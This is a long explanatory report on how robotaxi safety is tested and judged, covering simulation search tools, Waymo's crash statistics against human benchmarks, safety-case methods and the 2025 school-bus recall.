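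Foresee, which picks out risky moments in a drive for further testing, was tried on two research systems in the CARLA simulator. On the first, InterFuser, it picked 274 moments, using up to four ten-second clips per drive, and testing these produced about 94 collisions. Moments chosen at random produced 33, and those chosen by an earlier predictor that looks for unfamiliar camera images produced 65. An exhaustive search, which altered the traffic around every second of every drive, found 233 collisions in 66.5 hours of computing. Foresee found 40 per cent of these in 6.4 hours. On the second system, Transfuser, Foresee did little better than random choice, with 28 collisions against 21.

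Foresee also found failures that a broader search had missed. DriveFuzz, a tool that alters scenarios from the start, exposed 33 failures in InterFuser. On routes where DriveFuzz had found none, Foresee exposed 31 more.

The most instructive failures came from Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving platform, which differs from the software in its robotaxis. Foresee produced 25 collisions and five cases where the car got stuck. Typically, another car crowded into Apollo's lane, the planner swerved, and the control software overcorrected from side to side, by more each time, until the car left its lane and hit a wall, a pole or a bench. A tester who checked only whether Apollo avoided the other car would have counted these runs as successes.

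A failure count like this is not a crash rate, because Foresee deliberately selected dangerous moments. Naziri and Stocco describe their changes as small, but the tool picks the neighbouring car's steering angle at random from the simulator's full range, so some of the collisions may come from swerves too sharp for anyone to avoid. Before changing the planner, engineers have to check whether an attentive human could have avoided each collision. A search can also keep finding the same weakness. *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* criticizes most such methods for looking for the single most dangerous situation, when developers need a variety.

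### Unrealistic drivers, missing scenarios and tuning to the test

The most common objection to testing in simulation is that simulated drivers don't behave like real ones. Rahmani and colleagues note that popular simulators drive the other cars by simple rules or replay recorded paths. Neither method models a driver losing patience with a robotaxi. If the simulated drivers make room too readily, a planner that drives too boldly can pass its tests and then cause crashes on the road. If they are too aggressive, engineers waste time on failures that would never happen, and may make the car more timid than it should be.

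The Michigan team worked harder at this than most. Their simulated drivers sometimes overlook one of their six nearest neighbours for a while, and the team adjusted how often this happens until the mix of crashes resembled the real mix in Michigan. The simulated human crash rate, 2.93 per million miles, is close to the recorded 3.00, partly because the team tuned the drivers to crash records. They had no real-world data to check the simulated traffic density or the waiting times at signals, which matter most for a crowded street.

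Few researchers check whether tests in simulation and in reality give the same pass-or-fail result. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviewed 235 studies of how simulation differs from reality. Of these, 107 compared sensor data or perception, but only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. The review recommends running the same scenarios in simulation and in reality and reporting every combination of pass and fail. Here is an invented example with 200 scenarios.

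| | Pass on the track | Fail on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Pass in simulation | 171 | 9 |
| Fail in simulation | 12 | 8 |

The simulator and track results agree in 179 of 200 cases, or about 90 per cent, but the simulator missed 9 of the car's 17 failures on the track. A company that quoted only the agreement rate would conceal these misses. UN News reports that the new UN rules require virtual test tools to meet credibility criteria, and a table like this one would be a sensible requirement under them.

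Paired tests cannot help with scenarios that nobody has written down, which are among the unknowns that ISO 21448 asks developers to reduce. The 14 Michigan skills cover the crash types that made up 63.3 per cent of crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. That is a fair start, but the list is based on how humans crash, and it includes no police officer waving traffic through a red light, no coned-off lane and no flood. Liu and colleagues also leave out congestion, so a car that blocked a junction without touching anyone would not worsen its crash rate.

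Software that generates scenes can add to the list of test scenarios. Waymo's World Model, introduced in February 2026, produces matching camera and lidar data for scenes the company's cars have never encountered, including a tornado, an elephant and a flooded suburban street. Yet the Waymo car that drove into floodwater two months later had already detected the water. The company may never have simulated that road, at that speed, with water of uncertain depth. Generating an image of a flood does not test how the software decides whether to continue when it cannot determine if the water is passable, which is the decision that went wrong. Engineers therefore need to vary the information available to the car as well as the scene around it.

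Developers can also tune their software to the test without intending to cheat. Waymo uses its simulator for reinforcement learning as well as for testing, and a program called the Critic flags poor driving. Waymo says that the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from one large AI model. The company presents this as a strength, and it does speed up learning, but the three could share a blind spot. If the underlying model has not learned that a line of patrol cars can close a road, the simulator may never generate such a closure, the car may not obey one, and the Critic may not flag the mistake.

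An independent assessor can guard against this by keeping some scenarios secret. If the software passes 990 of 1,000 published scenarios but only 930 of 1,000 hidden ones of similar difficulty, the developers have probably tuned it to the published set. The hidden set loses its value once the developers see the failures and fix them, so the assessor needs a steady supply of new scenarios. Random traffic also helps, because no two laps in the Michigan town are alike and the software can't be tuned to a fixed test.

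Waymo says that "no amount of simulation" can reproduce the range of situations and reactions its cars meet when they drive without a human driver. Waymo benefits from this claim because it has so many driverless miles, but the floods and traffic breaks of 2026 support it.

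## What crash counts on public roads can show

Crash records from driverless miles also show how often people get hurt. They give stronger evidence when the fleet has driven farther and the type of crash is more common.

### How many miles are enough

Suppose a fleet has some event, such as a fatal crash, at an average rate of *F* per mile, and that the events are independent of one another. The chance of driving *n* miles without one is almost exactly exp(−*Fn*). To claim with confidence *C* that its true rate is below *F*, a company needs enough event-free miles that a fleet with rate *F* would have had only a 1 − *C* chance of the same luck. Setting exp(−*Fn*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives

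*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/*F*

To show with 95 per cent confidence that its event rate is lower than the human rate, the fleet has to drive three times the average human distance between events without having one, because −ln(0.05) is 3.0.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this calculation to American road deaths, using a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. They found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death, far more than any had driven by then. For crashes of every kind, which happen about 3 times per million miles, 1 million miles without a crash is enough.

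Each event that occurs raises the required value of *Fn*. The chance of at most one event is exp(−*Fn*)(1 + *Fn*), which falls to 5 per cent when *Fn* is 4.74. *Fn* has to reach 6.30 for two events and 7.75 for three.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no event | With one | With two | With three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.0109 | 275 million | 435 million | 578 million | 711 million |
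| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 23 million | 30 million | 37 million |
| Any recorded crash | 3 | 1.0 million | 1.6 million | 2.1 million | 2.6 million |

These distances are enough to show that a fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers, but not how much lower. Measuring a death rate to within 20 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, requires about 96 recorded deaths, because (1.96/0.2)² = 96. At the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

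### Waymo's record

In June 2026 Waymo (2026) reported on 220 million rider-only miles to the end of March. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 94 per cent fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death and 82 per cent fewer that caused any injury. In September Waymo extended the analysis to the end of June, covering more than 270 million miles, and the reductions were 95 and 82 per cent.

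The counts below are calculated from the rates and differences on the company's data page. The intervals use the exact Poisson method, a standard way of putting error bars on counts, and don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome, 271.3 million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
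| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

Chance cannot explain gaps this large, but some of the claims based on them are weaker. The September announcement says that "at least 841 people" avoided injury, but 841 is the central estimate of crashes avoided. The interval for that estimate starts at about 812 even if the human benchmark is exactly right. The June announcement says that Waymo's cars had no serious-injury crash in 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about 1.2 on average. A fleet only as safe as those drivers would have none about 30 per cent of the time.

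### The deaths

Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* counts three fatal collisions involving Waymo cars by late August 2026, none of them blamed on Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of the other vehicles, according to NBC Bay Area. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of an empty Waymo in Tempe, Arizona, and another driver then ran over the rider and fled, according to Boing Boing (2025).

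The third death was in Dallas in August 2026. An SUV hit a man in the road and knocked him into the opposite lane, where a Waymo also hit him, according to the preliminary police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*. Waymo said the man struck the left rear of its car, which had slowed to about 5 mph. The number of deaths may have risen since. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* reports that a driver in Phoenix hit a stopped Waymo at speed on November 16 and went to hospital in critical condition.

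Only the first two deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three over that distance. With two deaths, the 95 per cent interval for Waymo's death rate runs from 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles, so the true rate could be a twelfth of the national one or more than double it. The mileage would have been almost exactly enough to pass the test above if nobody had died, but with two deaths the fleet needs 578 million miles.

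*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes a less favourable reading by Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. In January 2026 Waymo had two deaths in 127 million miles, or one per 64 million, while American drivers travel about 80 million miles per death. Waymo now has two deaths in 271 million miles, or one per 136 million, which reverses the comparison.

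The comparison also mixed two units. Waymo explains the problem with two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each car crashed once in 100 miles. National death rates count each death once across all miles driven, whereas Waymo's record counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. If the average fatal crash killed one person and involved 1.5 vehicles (an invented figure), a typical human-driven car would be in a fatal crash every 53 million miles, more often than Waymo's cars were in January.

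Koopman estimated that a clear comparison of deaths between automated and human drivers needs about 2 billion miles, over which human drivers would have about 22 deaths. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that total in about eight years, or sooner as its fleet grows. The company agrees that it has driven too few miles to draw conclusions from deaths alone.

### How the human benchmark works

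Waymo's researchers start with police records of crashes and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where its cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, then divide the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles driven to get a benchmark crash rate. They raise the benchmark for injury crashes because NHTSA estimates that 32 per cent of these crashes are never reported to police. Without that correction, the 1,024 expected injury crashes would fall to about 700, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The benchmarks for serious injuries and airbags have no such correction, which probably makes Waymo's advantage there look smaller than it is.

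The next step, adjusting for busier streets, has a larger effect. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a tenth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.4. A robotaxi fleet that does 60 per cent of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 2 = 4.4. If it has 1.5 crashes per million miles, its rate is 66 per cent lower than that of people driving on the same mix of streets, but only 38 per cent lower than the city average. Waymo makes this adjustment by dividing the map into small cells and weighting the human crash rate in each by the miles its own cars drive there.

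Waymo's rate of injury crashes is similar in all five areas, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan, cites this consistency in support of the conclusions. But the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, so the gap between the 90 per cent reduction in San Francisco and the 65 per cent reduction in Los Angeles mostly reflects differences in human crash rates.

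The mileage data are annual averages, so the researchers cannot adjust for time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving then than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

### An independent count

Until 2025, companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a study of these reports by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. It counts the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. The IIHS merged 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 into 977 incidents, then discarded those that were not crashes, happened off public roads or had a human driving. Of the remaining 736, it judged 159 reportable, including doubtful cases. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64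 of these, over 50 million miles.

The automated cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas, a reduction of 68 per cent (interval 60 to 75). For crashes with injuries, the reduction is 81 per cent, close to Waymo's own figure.

The result depends on which crashes count. If Teoh and colleagues had included all 372 contacts reported for driverless Waymo cars, the rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, 83 per cent above the human figure. If they had included only the 25 clear cases, the rate would have been 88 per cent below it. The first comparison would be unfair because it compares every scrape reported for a robotaxi with only the human crashes reported to police. A robotaxi crash count is close to useless without its reporting threshold.

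Teoh and colleagues found Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco only 35 per cent lower than the human rate. Waymo had 25 crashes there, and an exact interval based on that count runs from 4 to 58 per cent lower. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be responsible. When police record few minor crashes, the human crash rate looks lower than it is. The data fit that explanation, because 53 per cent of the human crashes recorded around San Francisco involved an injury, against 29 per cent in Phoenix.

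The human crash rate also depends on the area chosen for comparison. Teoh and colleagues used the whole San Francisco urban area, including Oakland, where human drivers had 1.27 recorded injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's adjusted benchmark, before the correction for unreported crashes, is about 4.6. Waymo's cars drove mostly in the dense city, so comparing them with the lower benchmark probably understates their relative safety. Their injury crash rate was still 76 per cent below that benchmark, although this figure is based on five crashes.

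### The remaining objections

Henry Liu, who led the Michigan assessment, told Zipper in January that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" of automated vehicle safety. The IIHS study, published six months later, addresses much of this objection. It still relies on Waymo's mileage figures, but the gap would disappear only if Waymo had reported more than three times its true mileage.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and newer cars protect people better. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) summarises work by the insurer Swiss Re with Waymo, in which the cars had nine property-damage claims and two injury claims in 25.3 million miles. The rate of property-damage claims was 88 per cent below that of all human-driven cars and 86 per cent below that of recent models. For injury claims, the rate was 92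 and 90 per cent lower, respectively. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference, though two injury claims are a small sample.

Liu's objection that Waymo drives on slow streets is stronger, and removing freeways from the benchmark only partly answers it. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of human crashes. About 20 per cent of human crashes were on non-freeway roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had no crashes. Waymo's adjustment by location helps, but a single map cell can contain both a side street and a fast arterial road. Waymo also has too few freeway miles to report separately, so none of these results apply to the freeways where its cars drove into closed lanes in 2026.

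A robotaxi can crash with nobody inside to injure. Koopman reasons that a robotaxi that is empty half the time and carries one passenger the other half has, on average, a third as many people inside as a taxi with a driver and the same passengers. He would therefore expect a third as much harm to occupants. Empty cars do affect the injury figures, as 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study involved an empty car. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the 82 per cent reduction in airbag crashes matches the reduction in injuries.

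A company's crash rate also depends on the remote staff who help its cars, so it may not hold if the company spreads the same staff over many more cars. Missy Cummings argues that a company should disclose how much human help its cars receive before claiming that they are safe.

Koopman would also have companies "reset the odometer" after a major software update, since a new version could drive worse than the old one. Waymo replies that dividing its miles into smaller periods weakens the statistics. That is a poor reason not to reset the count for injuries. In a week of 4 million miles, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes and Waymo's cars about 3, so a release as bad as the average human would show up within days. A release that doubled Waymo's own rate would cause about 5 a week instead of 3, which would take longer to detect because the increase could easily be chance. For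 deaths, Waymo would need more than a year after a reset to reach 275 million miles.

Traffic injury statistics for San Francisco as a whole have not improved noticeably. Streetsblog NYC (2026) reports that injuries rose 2.6 per cent between 2023 and 2025, though its counts, 2,896 and 2,907, differ by only 0.4 per cent. By Waymo's own benchmark, its cars avoided roughly 270 police-recorded injury crashes across the Bay Area in the 18 months to June 2026. Even if all of these would have happened in the city, they would equal about 6 per cent of its injuries over 18 months, and other changes in traffic could easily hide a reduction of that size.

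Robotaxis may also add traffic. If each human-driven mile became two robotaxi miles, one of them empty, injury crashes would still fall by 64 per cent at Waymo's current rate. But robotaxi trips that replace walking or train journeys add car crashes.

### Which crashes remain

Waymo's record has improved least on human driving where one vehicle runs into the back of another, the typical crash of a dense queue.

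| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Front-to-rear crashes make up about 17 per cent of the human benchmark and 48 per cent of Waymo's injury crashes. Teoh and colleagues separated the striking car from the struck one in two-vehicle crashes and found that driverless Waymo cars hit the car in front twice and were hit from behind 13 times. The Waymo cars' rate of hitting the car in front was 91 per cent below the human rate. Their rate of being hit from behind was 40 per cent below the human rate, but the interval for that estimate ran from 65 per cent lower to 3 per cent higher.

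*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares types of crash across all American operators without needing mileage. Jang used a language model to sort the companies' reports into the categories of a national sample of police-recorded crashes, then compared each type's share of the two sets. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path had 0.23 to 0.46 times their share among human drivers' crashes, and single-vehicle crashes had 0.19 to 0.56 times theirs. The finding on turns is less certain because nobody could check directly how accurately the model identified those crashes.

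For rear-end crashes, Jang divided the number of times an automated car hit the vehicle in front by the number of times another vehicle hit it from behind. For human drivers this ratio is 1. For driverless cars it was 0.12, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.23. Without the largest operator it was 0.14, with a wider interval from 0 to 0.45. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front twice and were hit from behind 13 times, a ratio of 0.15.

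A low ratio could mean that automated cars rarely hit others, or that they brake in ways that cause others to hit them. Jang finds no sign of the second explanation, because automated cars were no more likely than human-driven ones to be stationary when struck. But this check would miss cars that braked too hard and were hit while still moving. The IIHS rates are better evidence against it, because driverless cars were hit at a lower rate than human drivers, which would be unlikely if their braking caused many extra collisions.

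Individual crashes are harder to interpret. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was stopped at a sign or signal. Two others may have followed phantom braking. In Denver in August 2026, a driver ran into a car and pushed it into a stopped Waymo. Both drivers said the Waymo had stopped for no reason, Waymo said it was yielding to a pedestrian, and police cited the driver at the back. A crash count doesn't show which account of the stop was right.

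The companies also write the reports themselves. Jang identified 26 crashes in which the damage showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the language model, working from the companies' descriptions, gave the same result in only seven. Anyone classifying these crashes should start from the points of contact rather than the descriptions.

### Operators that publish no mileage

American companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles their cars drive. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes how often people report an incident, how widely a system is used and how often it causes harm. A count may rise only because the fleet is growing, or be low because the fleet is small or reporting is poor.

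A crash count establishes little without the distance driven. Teoh and colleagues judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes reportable, 32 of them in San Francisco. Human drivers around that city would have had 32 in about 13 million miles. Cruise's crash rate there was lower than theirs only if its cars drove farther than that, and the federal data do not give the distance. The data also lack the distance for Zoox, which had ten reportable crashes, including those with and without a human supervisor.

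Tesla publishes even less detail. It reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI, but it redacts almost everything important in its reports. Tesla has now driven far enough for its crash record to be informative. In Austin, where Waymo's benchmark is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, about 920,000 miles without an injury crash would show that a fleet beats human drivers, and Tesla had driven about a million unsupervised miles by September 2026. To show that its fleet does, Tesla would have to publish its unsupervised miles by month and city, along with the crashes from the same months and their unredacted descriptions.

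Even complete reports can mislead if researchers take them at face value. Waymo enters "none" for the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. In Jang's data, a search for "none" returned 455 Waymo crashes and only one from any other company. Fleets also tow cars that cannot resume driving themselves, even after light damage. If any tow marks a crash as serious, backing crashes appear ten times as common among the serious crashes of automated cars as among those of human-driven cars. The excess disappears when only tows of the other vehicle count.

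### What the counts leave out

Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car. That matches police records, but it omits crashes that a badly placed robotaxi can cause without being touched. On a rainy Saturday in October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. More than two minutes later, an SUV pulling around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck reported back pain. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the crash does not appear in the company's rate.

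Crash counts also classify each crash only by its worst injury. In Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot. The car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency crews lifted it off. The record shows one minor injury, but engineers need to know why nobody moved the car.

Many of the failures that worry cities involve no collision. Waymo's crash rate excludes the car that blocked an ambulance in Austin, the cars that stalled during the San Francisco blackout, and the 24 closed-lane events in the two freeway recalls. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars were driving past stopped school buses. Reviewers need separate rates for these failures, such as traffic violations and minutes of blocked lane per million miles, because a fleet can lower its crash rate by stopping more often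 and blocking more streets.

Rare failures that affect many cars at once also violate the mileage formula's assumption that events are independent. Suppose a software fault would cause 100 injury crashes in a single hour, but only once in 500 million miles. On average it would add 0.2 injury crashes per million miles, almost a third of Waymo's present rate. A fleet that had driven 271 million miles would still have a 58 per cent chance of never having encountered it. Because the crash record can miss such faults, the company has to look for them in rehearsals.

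## Making the safety case and controlling every software change

In a safety case, a company has to explain how its test results, failure rehearsals and crash counts together show that its service is safe on particular streets with the software it is about to release. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) sets out Waymo's method and traces the idea to other industries, which often adopted it after a disaster. It cites the inquiries into the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

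*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that the manufacturer of an ADS has to explain how each piece of evidence contributes to safety, whereas makers of driver-assistance systems only had to collect the documents that each standard requires. The ADS manufacturer may have to defend its reasoning again in court after a crash.

### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Suppose a company claims that its robotaxi will not enter a junction unless there is room beyond it. Its evidence is 2,000 simulated crossings in which the car never stopped inside the junction. The argument is that simulated queues move like real ones and that the cars will run the software the engineers tested. But real drivers may take the last space more often than simulated ones, and engineers may have changed the software since the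 test. Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. The company has to answer it with more evidence or narrow the claim, for example to junctions where its logs match the simulated queues.

Engineers often draw these links as a tree, in a format called Goal Structuring Notation. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the format helps reviewers find gaps but offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed STPA, has argued that such trees encourage confirmation bias. Waymo uses tables in ordinary language instead. Favarò and colleagues accept that Leveson's criticism may apply to these too, so they added one column for the limits of the evidence and another for the alternatives they rejected and why.

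For each release criterion, Waymo has to argue that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the cars meet it. A company that didn't have to justify its criteria could prove that its cars meet a target set too low. Careful formatting cannot make up for a poor product, though, and the 2023 paper says that "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS".

### A short case for a crowded city centre

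Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis in a crowded city centre, on streets with speed limits up to 30 mph, from 6 a.m. to midnight, except in heavy rain or during large events. Its main claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk under those conditions, and five further claims have to support it. The evidence in the table is invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
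|---|---|---|
| The cars injure fewer people than careful human drivers do, in every group of road users | 20 million rider-only miles in other cities, and tests against a model of an attentive driver | The miles come from earlier software and emptier streets |
| The cars do not block junctions or hold up traffic for long | Simulated queues, and logs of waiting times | Simulated drivers make room more readily than real ones |
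| The cars obey police officers, road closures and school buses | 60 staged encounters with officers, all passed, and similar tests for closures and buses | Real officers give signals that nobody staged |
| A car that cannot continue stops out of the way, and staff clear it within minutes | Rehearsals with the data link cut and with a surge of requests | A real blackout also jams the streets that recovery crews need |
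| Software updates do not weaken any of the other claims | Engineers rerun every old test on each release | Two features that work separately may clash in a scene that no test contains |

The claim about police officers is much weaker than the injury claim, which has the most data behind it. By the same formula used to calculate how many miles a fleet must drive without a crash, 60 passes out of 60 are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5 per cent. At that rate, a fleet that met 40 officers a day could disobey two of them daily. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 passes in a row, and even those would cover only the kinds of signal it had staged. It could instead accept the delays of having the car stop for anyone who seems to be directing traffic and wait for remote staff.

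The claim about software updates is the weakest point, because the rest of the case depends on it. If an update changes how the cars drive, the 20 million miles were driven by a version that is no longer on the road. Also, if the company is 95 per cent sure of each of the five claims and the doubts are independent, it can be only 77 per cent sure that all five are true.

### UL 4600, ISO/TS 5083 and Waymo's criteria

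UL 4600, a standard from the American safety organisation UL, covers how to build and judge a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), extends to tools, engineering processes over the vehicle's whole life, and human work such as maintenance, so an assessor can use it to find that a company has ignored maintenance. It does not prescribe a test or set an acceptable crash rate. "We're not standardizing the product," Koopman said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, when UL issued the first edition in 2020.

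ISO/TS 5083 is an international technical specification on the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems, so it deals more with the engineering that produces the evidence. The 2023 Waymo paper lists it among the documents that define acceptable risk through acceptance criteria. Each criterion has a validation target, the value a company must reach to argue that it has met the criterion. Companies and regulators have not agreed on common target values.

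Waymo says in *Safe to Deploy* (2025) that it applies its twelve release criteria before it releases safety-relevant software updates, expands into new areas or introduces new vehicles. Six of the criteria concern how the car drives. The other six require Waymo to analyse hazards, deal with security weaknesses, verify each requirement, resolve reported bugs, close open risks on time and monitor the fleet. Favarò and colleagues explain that staff assume the worst plausible injury when they assess a bug, and that they track any risk above "very low" against a deadline.

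No criterion formally outranks another, although a single event has been enough to block one deployment and restrict another. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study at several companies, similarly describes developers combining requirements, measurements and engineering judgement without a universal threshold. Judgement is unavoidable, but it lets a safety board that is keen to launch excuse one bad result by pointing to eleven good ones. A company can guard against this by deciding in advance which results would each be enough to stop a release.

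### Companies that mark their own work

The company chooses the criteria, runs the tests, selects the evidence and decides whether it is good enough. In 2021 Waymo proposed that federal regulation should begin with manufacturers certifying their own safety cases. Critics object that outsiders then have to take the result on trust.

At Waymo, the team that writes the safety case is separate from the people who run the tests, and another internal reviewer checks for bias. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the testing firm TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. The auditors read policy documents, interviewed staff and observed remote assistance for several days. They concluded that both programmes followed the industry's best practice, and that the safety case programme also met ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases.

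These checks have some value, since a company with a sloppy process would probably fail them. But TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo writes and manages its safety case, and the announcement does not mention any test of whether the claims about the cars are true. That same month, Waymo was still updating its fleet to stop the cars from driving past school buses. A stronger audit would let the assessor see the numerical targets, choose some of the scenarios and run the release software on them.

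### Releasing in stages

Before launch, a safety case is mostly predictions. The company can check them at limited risk by removing one safeguard at a time. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Stage | What the company can learn | Halt if |
|---|---|---|
| Test drivers aboard | How the software handles the local streets | A replay of a driver's takeover shows that the car would have hit someone or ignored an officer, a closure or a school bus |
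| Empty cars | Whether cars recover with nobody aboard | A car touches a pedestrian or cyclist, or blocks a lane for more than 5 minutes |
| Staff riders | Whether people can board, get out and reach help | A rider cannot get out safely, or waits more than a minute for an answer |
| Public riders, in limited hours and areas | Whether crashes match the prediction | Three injury crashes occur within the first million miles |
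| Wider service | Whether rare and citywide problems appear | A fault returns after the company has declared it fixed, or urgent requests wait more than 30 seconds |

Replays are necessary in the first stage because a good test driver takes over before anything goes wrong, so the crash record doesn't show what the car would have done. Staff riders also make problems harder to notice because they are patient and know whom to call when the car stops in an odd place. The company should therefore record how long each staff rider waited as well as whether they complained.

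The limit of three injury crashes allows for chance. If the company has predicted 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, which is close to Waymo's record, a release that meets the prediction will have three or more in a million miles about 3 per cent of the time. A release only as safe as the human drivers in Waymo's benchmark, with 3.8 per million miles, will reach the limit about 73 per cent of the time. A limit of two would halt 89 per cent of releases at the human rate, but also 16 per cent of those that meet the prediction. In the earlier stages the cars drive too few miles for a crash rate to mean much, so a single serious event has to be enough to halt the release.

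The company can order a halt without taking every car off the road, by removing a street, an hour or a type of situation from the ODD, or by returning the cars to the previous software. It should decide in advance who may order a halt, and that person should not also be responsible for growth.

A mature service goes through a shorter version of these stages with every update, and the stages can miss a fault that rarely appears.

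### The school bus failure

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software had a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The law and the feature are each sensible on their own.

Waymo's report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains how they came into conflict. Software that Waymo released on August 20, 2025 changed how its cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then made the car move off while the bus still had its signals on. Engineers who examined only the older feature would have found nothing new, because the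 change was in the predictions it used.

Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September. On September 22, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo's field monitoring detected the event, which the company later identified as the first of its kind. In October its engineers traced a rise in such events to its cause. On October 30 the Field Safety Committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it across the fleet between November 5 and 17. The fixed software no longer ranks clearing the way above staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on.

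Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations for events between September 25 and November 14. On December 2, its Safety Board reviewed the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall. Waymo filed the recall on December 10 for 3,067 vehicles. It knew of no collisions.

The committee ordered the fix 38 days after the first known event. The fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), so it covered roughly 11 million miles in that time.

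Media reports of the problem led NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 violations. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes one in which a car stopped and then drove on while a student was crossing. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., and Waymo refused.

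### Why the fix did not settle the matter

Waymo said it believed the November 17 update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The Austin district reported five violations in November after Waymo had said the software was updated. Some of those cars may not have had the fix, since the rollout took 12 days, but violations continued after the rollout ended.

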